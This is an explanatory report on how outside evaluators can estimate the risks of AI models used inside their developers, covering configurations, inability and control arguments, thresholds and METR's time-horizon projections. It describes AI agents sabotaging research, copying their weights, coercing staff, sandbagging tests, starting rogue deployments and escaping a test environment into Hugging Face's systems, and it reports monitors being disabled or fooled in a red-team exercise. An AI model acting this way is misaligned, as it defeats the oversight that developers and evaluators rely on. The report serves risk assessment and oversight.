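# Estimating the risks of AI models used inside their developers from outside tests

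## Internal use of AI models and what outsiders can test

Internal use is a developer's use of an AI model within its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. Staff at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their company's models to write code, run experiments, produce training data and test other models. They often use the newest model this way weeks or months before customers can. Outside organisations test many of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, but they get only brief, remote access, and the version they test usually differs from the one staff use. To estimate the risk of the internal version, outsiders have to rely on these tests and on whatever the developer chooses to disclose.

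Researchers define internal use differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define "internal deployment" as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it similarly. Under that definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed once it goes on sale, even if staff keep running a less restricted version of it on the company's servers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore include any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. The wider definition is better for estimating risk, because the damage a model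 could do inside a company depends on what it can access there, and a public launch does not change that.

### Why a model can carry risk before release

Much safety testing takes place shortly before a model's public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests advanced AI models, argues that this is too late. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. During internal use, and perhaps even during training, an agent could sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. The post compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before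 deployment.

Employees are the other source of danger. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) consider an insider who uses an internal model for weapons work or a cyberattack, tampers with the training of its successor, or steals its weights. They mostly set aside outside hackers because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one.

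Developers have a reason to accept looser restrictions on internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the company controls the environment and that the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. This gives reasonable protection against some kinds of misuse, but weak protection against an agent that misbehaves on its own. In February 2026, Anthropic took the second risk seriously enough to hold a 24-hour review of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before most staff could use it, which the company had never done before. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, the review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

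*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual case of this danger. In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How long models stay inside

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues both take this figure from OpenAI's own publications. Anthropic gave staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only a limited group of outside partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

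Other cases are less completely documented. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. They also mention TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms, so a period of internal use does not always end in a release.

Outsiders cannot tell how long developers typically use a model internally before release, because few dates are on record and those are known only because somebody chose to disclose them. Delaney and colleagues see a trend towards shorter periods, citing three weeks of safety testing for OpenAI's GPT-5. But according to their footnote, three weeks is how long METR had access to GPT-5 before release. OpenAI may have been using the model for much longer, which weakens the comparison.

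### One model in two configurations

A model always runs as part of a configuration, which consists of a model checkpoint and its safeguards, scaffold, tools, inference budget and permissions. The tested configuration is the one an evaluator ran, and the internal configuration is the one the developer's staff and systems run. For example, a company might offer a model to the public as a chatbot and also use it as an agent to fix faults in the company's own training code.

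A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. The chatbot runs on a finished checkpoint. The coding agent may have started on an earlier one, or may already run on a later, unreleased one. Mythos Preview went through several checkpoints. Staff began using an early one in February, Anthropic ran most of its reported tests on the final one, and the slower biology trials used an earlier one. Although Anthropic had access to every version, it inferred that this earlier checkpoint was comparable to the final one because it did about as well on automated tests.

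Safeguards stop a model from giving harmful help or limit what people do with it. They include training the model to refuse, filters that block certain requests and answers, monitoring, and rules of use. The chatbot will decline to write an attack on a company's network, but refusals would get in the way of the coding agent, which may need to handle security code all day. The extreme case is the helpful-only model, which the developer trains to comply with requests without the public version's refusals. Kwon and Casper write that developers often use such models for research. Delaney and colleagues give the narrower example of Anthropic running its helpful-only Mythos Preview in evaluations, which does not show that an engineer's everyday coding agent lacks refusals.

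Two models that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show how different safeguards alone can make two configurations. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Mythos 5 and the general-use Claude Fable 5 as identical, except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers) and gives degraded responses on some other topics. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would learn little about how well the same model can break into software without those safeguards.

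The scaffold, which evaluators also call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The chatbot's scaffold does little more than pass messages back and forth, perhaps with a web search. The coding agent's scaffold runs a loop in which the model opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. Tools are the programs that the model can call, and the coding agent's are an editor, a command line and the test suite. The inference budget is the amount of computing, tokens or money that the model may use on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The chatbot has to answer within seconds or minutes because a user is waiting, while the agent can work on one fault through the night.

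Permissions are the systems, data and actions that the developer lets a model reach. They differ from tools. A command line is a tool, and permissions determine whether it gives access to an empty practice machine or to the company's computing cluster. The chatbot has no permissions inside the company, while the agent needs at least to read the training code, which exposes it to some of the firm's most closely held methods. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read from permission to write (for example, to draft the code that will train the next model) and permission to execute (for example, to add that code to the company's codebase without waiting for anyone's approval). They describe review by a human engineer as the best practice at the time, and expect the volume of machine-written code to strain it.

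### Access and applications

Kwon and Casper compare internal with external use in three respects, including configuration and access. A customer reaches a model through an interface that meters and logs requests and allows few changes. An employee may be able to connect the model to other systems or rewrite its system prompt, the instructions that precede every exchange. In the running example, a customer can only ask the chatbot questions, while an engineer can give the coding agent new instructions and connections, and could direct it to do something harmful, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. The users can also be models. One model may call on several others with hardly any human involvement, and the combination may behave in ways that none of them does alone.

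Third, internal models can serve different purposes from products sold to outside customers. A developer can apply a model to detailed records of its users' behaviour, to strategy that draws on confidential information, or to AI research itself. Kwon and Casper regard this last use as upstream of every public product, because decisions about internal use influence which models the company will later sell, and when.

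Much of the comparison describes what developers can do, with a few public remarks by executives as evidence of what they actually do. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on which resources internal systems could reach. Anthropic has since stated, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, that it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than it gave earlier models. Affordances here are the resources and opportunities to act that a system has. This change is in the direction Kwon and Casper describe, but Anthropic does not list the systems involved or report how often a human checked.

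### What an outside evaluator runs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks, weapons work or autonomous AI research. It does not measure whether the model would do these things unprompted, or what would happen if it did.

A common test in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise. Cybench, one of the test sets in Anthropic's card, is a collection of these exercises. The evaluator typically gives the model a command line in a closed-off environment that contains software with a weakness and a short string of text, the flag, hidden behind it. The model has to find the weakness, exploit it and hand in the flag, so scoring is automatic.

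Biology tests are slower, and they often measure what a model adds to a person's performance. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already in the published literature. According to Delaney and colleagues, some participants had a helpful-only version of the new model, some had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and some had no model. Anthropic reports that participants performed better with the new model. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan, whether from a participant or a model working in a scaffold, had critical shortcomings. In the trials with people, the model had search and research tools, and the results might have differed with another configuration.

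Developers run such tests themselves and invite others to run more. METR focuses on how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Apollo Research, which published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, mainly looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for risks to national security and public safety.

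These organisations normally receive a checkpoint through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and collect the reply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators can often see only the model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and that they have days for work that needs weeks. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators seldom have time to design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a run that failed. In the running example, they have something close to the chatbot's checkpoint, perhaps with its filters off, inside a scaffold of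 their own, but they don't have the company's code or computing cluster.

Outsiders can have many levels of access short of an employee's, so "without direct access" is a matter of degree. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that developers have let some evaluators query helpful-only versions of models and, in at least one case, their most advanced internal models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. This gave close access to a safeguard, but the work tested the monitoring rather than the full capabilities of the agents' model. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved, so they had less access to the model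 itself than an ordinary evaluator with an API key.

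## The argument from a test result to internal risk

Suppose that an outside evaluator gives the chatbot's model a set of hacking exercises and the model fails nearly all of them. The evaluator would like to conclude that the company's coding agent is unlikely to break into systems it should stay out of. But the agent runs in a different configuration, so the result supports this conclusion only if five premises are true:

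1. The tested model is as capable as the internal one, or the evaluator can put a limit on the difference. If staff have already moved the coding agent to a newer checkpoint that solves the exercises, the test was accurate but about the wrong model.
2. The test drew out as much ability as the internal configuration would. The evaluator may have allowed one attempt of an hour, while the agent works all night, reads its error messages and starts again. The same model can fail under the evaluator's limits and succeed without them.
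3. The score reflects the model's ability. A model that recognises the exercise as a test might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A fault in the exercise software could also make the flag impossible to find.
4. A model below the capability threshold (the level of ability at which a stated kind of harm becomes plausible) would do only acceptable harm with its internal permissions and at the scale on which the company runs it. An agent that already holds the password to the computing cluster does not need to hack anything. Scale matters because an attack that works once in a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once if agents try it a hundred times.
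5. The facts that outsiders cannot check are as the developer states them. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR accepted OpenAI's word that the model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight. If that were untrue, the model would be more dangerous than METR supposed, with exactly the same test scores.

When a premise fails, the internal agent may still be harmless, but the test result is no longer a reason to think so. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and whose doubts are independent, can be only 59% sure that all five hold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. It treats each claim as true or false, and suggests that later versions assign probabilities and carry them through to the conclusion.

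A large margin makes some of the premises easier to satisfy. If the model fails even very easy exercises, a slightly better checkpoint or scaffold inside the company probably won't change the outcome, though the margin doesn't help when an agent already has any password it would need.

### The inability argument

Until about 2025, developers mostly justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not do anything seriously dangerous, which researchers call the inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives its standard form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases.

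The argument starts with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list the ways in which users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. They then design safe proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out any of these plans. For a plan in which an AI system steals a stronger model's weights through the company's network, *Safety Cases* gives the example of finding weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.

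To test for a hidden ability, the developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the task and checks that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this training would have revealed the ability, that the model will not acquire it during use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

This claim is strong because it covers any realistic setting, including a server with no monitoring and ample computing power. If it holds, an evaluator doesn't need to know much about the company's safeguards or permissions, and a test of the public checkpoint also covers internal use of that checkpoint. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and in November 2024 they wrote that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or not. Lawrence Chan of METR describes the same reliance in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI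 model safety might be about to break*, published around the start of 2025.

The argument stops working when models pass the tests. Clymer and colleagues rated it practical and potentially strong, but weak at scaling to more capable systems. A model that could do half of all cognitive work, by economic value, could probably also do some of the things on the red team's list. Models were already approaching this point on biology tests in 2024. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, in July, and by September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the same article that inability arguments would fail within a year.

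He was right about some harms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using each company's most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. But they could not make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Part of the inability argument therefore still held in 2026, but by then it depended on how well the company could investigate and respond.

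Clymer and colleagues had expected this change. They thought developers would move from inability arguments to control arguments, which hold that a model cannot cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it. For still more capable models, developers would need to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning it could cause great harm but reliably will not. Eventually, people might have to defer to AI advisers that had been shown to be trustworthy.

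To test control, evaluators assume that the model is trying to beat the safeguards and check whether it could. In March 2026, a METR researcher took the model's role and attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's reasoning.

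The move to control arguments seriously limits what outside evaluators can test, because these arguments are about particular safeguards, and those inside the company differ from those on the public product. An evaluator with only an API key can test whether the chatbot refuses to write an attack, but not whether anyone would notice the company's coding agent carrying one out.

### Choosing a capability threshold

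An inability claim must specify what the model cannot do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the claim into capability red lines and calls for evidence that the model does not cross any of them. Large developers publish similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, summarises its member developers' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction. Developers regard the risk from such a model as intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

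Turning a description like this into a test score takes several steps. Goemans and colleagues begin with a threat actor, a method and a target: a technical non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model crosses the threshold if it raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Their proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The passing score should come from experiments in which real non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only an internet search. If the experiments are too difficult to run, experts estimate the scores. The experimental scores are uncertain because volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers.

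The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of testing against a threshold. In the quickest, the developer compares the new model with a reference model it already assessed as safe, and accepts the new one if it is no more capable. Otherwise the developer can test whether the model provides a bottleneck skill, one that experts believe attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The most direct method is to have novices simulate a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. An outsider with a few days of API access can make the comparison but will rarely have time for the simulation.

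A threshold is most useful if the developer sets it before the tests, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise put it just above whatever its model scored. The company could also keep the score below the threshold less visibly, as Goemans and colleagues warn, by choosing exercises that the model is bad at. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in established risk management, where an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses any.

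Even an accurate upper bound on a model's ability can't show that the model is safe unless it is compared with the level of ability that would be dangerous. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and estimated an upper bound of 20 hours on the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. METR judged that two dangers would require considerably more ability than this: AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and systems that can get hold of computing resources and run independently of people.

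On the tenfold speed-up, METR argued that people would still need to check the model's code, and that in at least some areas checking takes more than a tenth as long as writing the code by hand. If so, the work as a whole cannot go ten times faster, however quickly the model writes. This reasoning assumes that people check the code in detail. A company could remove that limit by letting agents add code without review, though this would lead to more mistakes, and an outside evaluator might not know about it.

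Thresholds designed for public release can also be wrong for internal use. The non-expert in the cyber template has little in common with a developer's own engineers, who are already skilled, or with an agent with permission to change training code. A model well below the novice threshold can still be useful to a malicious employee.

### Two positions from METR

METR's January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that testing shortly before release suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that an AI model can harm other people before anyone buys it. Testing before release does little to prevent theft of the weights, and if the tests come after internal use has begun, employees may already have misused the model. A company can switch off the API to stop misuse by customers, and it can end internal use too, but the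 weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

Ten months later, in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR treated benchmark results as "rough upper-bound estimates" of real-world abilities and impacts, because agents had rarely done as well in real-world settings as on benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

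These positions are compatible. The January post is about when developers test and which dangers they test for, and it recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It does not say that scores are uninformative. The later claim is about how scores compare with performance in practice. METR used the earlier point in designing its November assessment. Because the risks it was studying could arise before release, it estimated what OpenAI might develop over the following six months and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model for some time.

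But the November bound covers less than the January post does. METR left out misuse. It also left out sabotage inside the company, which it thought might need much deeper cooperation with the developer to assess convincingly. A limit on what agents can do with software is also no evidence of how well a company protects its weights.

### Whether benchmarks overstate ability

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives good evidence that agents do worse in practice than on tests. It studies SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software and an automated grader runs tests on each fix. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI fixes as they would any other contribution. It also showed them human fixes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. Even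 after METR corrected for this strictness, about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept.

Training is a plausible reason for a gap in this direction. METR (2026), in a note by a main contributor to its time-horizon study, points out that developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade. Models therefore get much more practice at problems that resemble benchmarks than at work with vague goals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the related criticism that, in the original time-horizon study, no model then available had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

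The opposite worry is that tests fail to show all that a model can do. The SWE-bench study partly supports this too, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the work after a review. METR says that better prompting and elicitation could probably fix many of the problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on the models' abilities. A coding agent inside a developer may well have instructions about the company's standards, comments from reviewers and several chances to respond, all of which the models in the study lacked. Some of the gap between benchmark and practice could therefore close inside the company, where an outsider would not see it.

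METR looked for ways it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised this to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted as successes the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR judged that even this highest estimate was far from concerning. But the 20-hour ceiling is projected from the measured time horizon, so a higher starting estimate would raise the ceiling too. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR could not verify this.

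Benchmarks also stop giving a useful upper bound on a model's abilities when the model can solve their hardest tasks. In the January 2026 note, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is above the ceiling that METR had set two months earlier for OpenAI's models up to April 2026. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which Understanding AI said made its abilities difficult to bound from above. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* attributes the problem to the small number of long tasks, which leaves the upper end of the estimate less certain than the lower end.

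How far evaluators can trust benchmarks as an upper bound also depends on the harm. METR's 2026 assessment found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions than at work whose results are easy to check. Coding scores may therefore overstate the danger of a long, concealed sabotage campaign. But success at finding software flaws is easy to check, since an exploit either works or does not, and METR lists this among the tasks on which agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Evaluators should therefore expect a much smaller gap between test results and real performance for cyberattacks.

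## How far the internal model may be ahead of the tested one

One way to put an upper limit on how far the internal model could be ahead is to compare it with a reference model, one that somebody has already assessed. This requires information about the internal model, which outsiders often lack. Another way is to project the tested model's measured ability forward in time. This requires a past trend and an estimate of the lead time, which is how long the best internal model has existed before outsiders can test it or its equal.

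### Comparison with a reference model

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer of general-purpose AI can leave out parts of the risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each severe risk, such as cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model.

A reference model must either predate the code, which came out in July 2025, or have gone through the developer's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. If it qualifies through an assessment, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must also have the developer's report. The developer must know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes that developers know this about their own models. For anyone else's model, the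 developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other good reason to think the risk is unacceptable.

A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets all of these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The developer may ignore negligible measurement error and small gains that add no material risk.
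- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably add material risk, and has no other reason to expect more risk.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Equal scores are therefore not enough. Suppose a company moves its coding agent to a new checkpoint that does no better on benchmarks than the chatbot's, and then lets the agent change training code without review. The Code compares versions of a model, and lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk. Being able to change training code without review would probably disqualify the agent for the risk of losing control, even though its scores had not changed.

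The rules also make it hard for small increases to add up unnoticed. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an older one cannot normally become the reference for the next model, so the developer must use a model with a full assessment or one from before July 2025. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

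A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation, and the developer need not publish a summary of its risk assessment. The comparison therefore matters to outsiders, because the developer's judgement can determine whether outsiders test the model.

An outsider could not apply these rules alone. The code requires good knowledge of the reference model because a developer may want to compare its new model with a competitor's. But an outsider may have tested the public model at length and know almost nothing about the internal one. They could easily say that they know of no relevant differences, but this would be worthless as evidence. They would also need benchmark scores for the internal model, either from the developer or by running the tests themselves. Even then, equal scores mean little if both models solve almost all of the benchmark.

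Outsiders can make a looser comparison with some cooperation from the developer. METR had concluded that further "incremental" development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to let AI systems automate AI research or survive independently of people. It defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no change in architecture or affordances that mattered for risk. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met this definition, since its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and its results on other benchmarks improved mildly. For this judgment, METR could query the new model and relied on OpenAI's answers about training and internal use. METR noted that defining progress by the resulting ability is circular, and it plans to use calendar time or growth in computing instead.

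### Anthropic's rule for testing again

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to specify how far a model could advance before it needed new tests. The first version, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post criticising a later revision, quotes this rule.

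Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in method. Suppose a company trains a new model with a better method, and it does as well on relevant tasks as the old model would have with four times the computing. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, even if the company used no more chips.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which applied from May 2025, kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months instead of three. Anthropic would first run automated tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. This meant that its effective compute on dangerous subjects had grown at least fourfold, or that six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. A model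 that met neither condition needed no further testing unless a senior officer ordered an assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish a new assessment within about a month.

The longer interval dates from October 2024. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had completed one round of tests three days late and extended the interval to avoid rushed work. This probably improved the tests, but it also allowed more progress between them. The first policy had mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin for growth before a model reached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

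Outsiders could not have checked the fourfold condition, because they would have needed to know how much computing Anthropic used and how much its methods had improved. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. Even if outsiders had trusted the company to follow the rule, they would have known only that staff were probably using a model less than fourfold ahead, in effective compute, of the last one fully assessed. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a lead in effective compute into an increase in a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

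The time limit is much easier for an outsider to use, because they can treat any test as out of date after six months without knowing anything about the company's training. But the company may already have had a better model on the day of the test, and an outsider can't tell this from the test's age.

Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company commits to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models, but include internal models only when Anthropic judges that these could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. If a report mentions no internal model, outsiders can conclude that Anthropic saw no significant extra risk, but staff may still have had a newer model.

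Williams and Freund welcome the attention to internal models, but point out that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* required independent review only in narrow circumstances. The policy also includes a broader aim to have credible outside parties review the reports. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review.

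### Projecting the time horizon

Models can improve a little or a great deal in six months. Outsiders can account for the pace of progress by projecting a model's time horizon forward.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured this with 170 software tasks. They included 90 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and general programming, some longer AI research problems, and short exercises that help measure older, weaker models. METR estimated how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then had the model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

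A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. It also does not mean that the model can do any job a person could finish in that time. The model had an 80% chance of success only on much shorter tasks, of about 30 minutes.

If the time horizon grows exponentially, its future value is:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the measured time horizon, t is the lead time and d is the horizon's doubling time. The internal model's horizon should be twice as long as the tested model's if the lead time is one doubling time, and four times as long if it is two.

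In November 2025, METR was working with two trends from its original research, one with a doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of four months. Its update *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h0 is 162 minutes. With a lead time of 182 days, about half a year, the formula gives these results:

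| Doubling time | Growth in 182 days | Projected time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | about 11 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | about 7 hours |
| 196.5 days | 1.9 times | about 5 hours |

The choice of trend changes the estimate by slightly more than a factor of two. The uncertainty in the starting measurement has a larger effect. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 75 to 350 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, the lower bound gives an estimate of about 5 hours and the upper bound about 24.

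The uncertainty in a single model's time horizon overstates the uncertainty about relative progress. METR points out that much of the error comes from the selection of tasks, which affects all models in similar ways. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, for example, both the old and the new model will appear too capable, but the ratio between their time horizons may still be about right. An outsider can therefore be more confident that an internal model's time horizon is twice the tested model's than that it is 5 hours.

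Individual models also depart from the trend, so a curve that fits several years of progress well can still predict one company's next model poorly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a time horizon only about 18% longer than that of GPT-5, released in August. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon should have more than doubled between the two releases.

### METR's six-month projection

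METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop by about April 2026, so it made what it called an "aggressive" projection. It began with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from existing data to see how much an estimate varies. Each sample gave a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR projected each sample forward from 60 days before the model's release, since OpenAI might already have been using something equally good by then. For every future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one sample in forty exceeded.

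This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured value. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it used that figure as the ceiling in its risk assessment. The simple formula also gives a result below 20 hours if it starts from the central estimate. Adding METR's 60 days to the 182 gives 242 days, and even with the 89-day doubling time, the result is just under 18 hours.

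METR illustrated the ceiling with tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, or writing an efficient program for perfect play in a complicated form of noughts and crosses. Agents on the existing trend would probably fail at such tasks more than half the time. METR also expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter as long, so agents would still often fail at work that takes a person a day.

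METR concluded from this that OpenAI's agents were very unlikely to cause an AI takeover in the following six months if progress stayed on trend. It warned that an exceptional breakthrough in methods or an especially large increase in computing could make the projection wrong. It had also been making projections for only about eight months, so it had little experience of how well they work.

### How the projection compares with later models

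Models reached the range of METR's worst case quickly. METR later put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. Even with the 89-day doubling time, the fastest of the three trends, the formula gives about 5½ hours for a model three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 7 hours for one four months after. Both Anthropic models had time horizons more than twice as long as that trend suggests.

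Opus 4.6 was still below METR's worst case for April of 13 hours 25 minutes, but Mythos Preview exceeded it a month early. The figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit, so it is unclear whether any model passed METR's 20-hour ceiling.

A change in the tasks probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The same model, GPT-5, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's January 2026 update. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained by the same proportion, its starting value would be about 4 hours 13 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. The 89-day trend would then predict a time horizon of about 8½ hours after three months and nearly 11 after four. This correction is rough, partly because a further fix by METR in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

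METR had also projected OpenAI's models, while both later measurements are of Anthropic's, so they cannot show that OpenAI had such a model by March. But they do show what was possible at the time, which matters to an outsider estimating how far ahead any leading developer might be.

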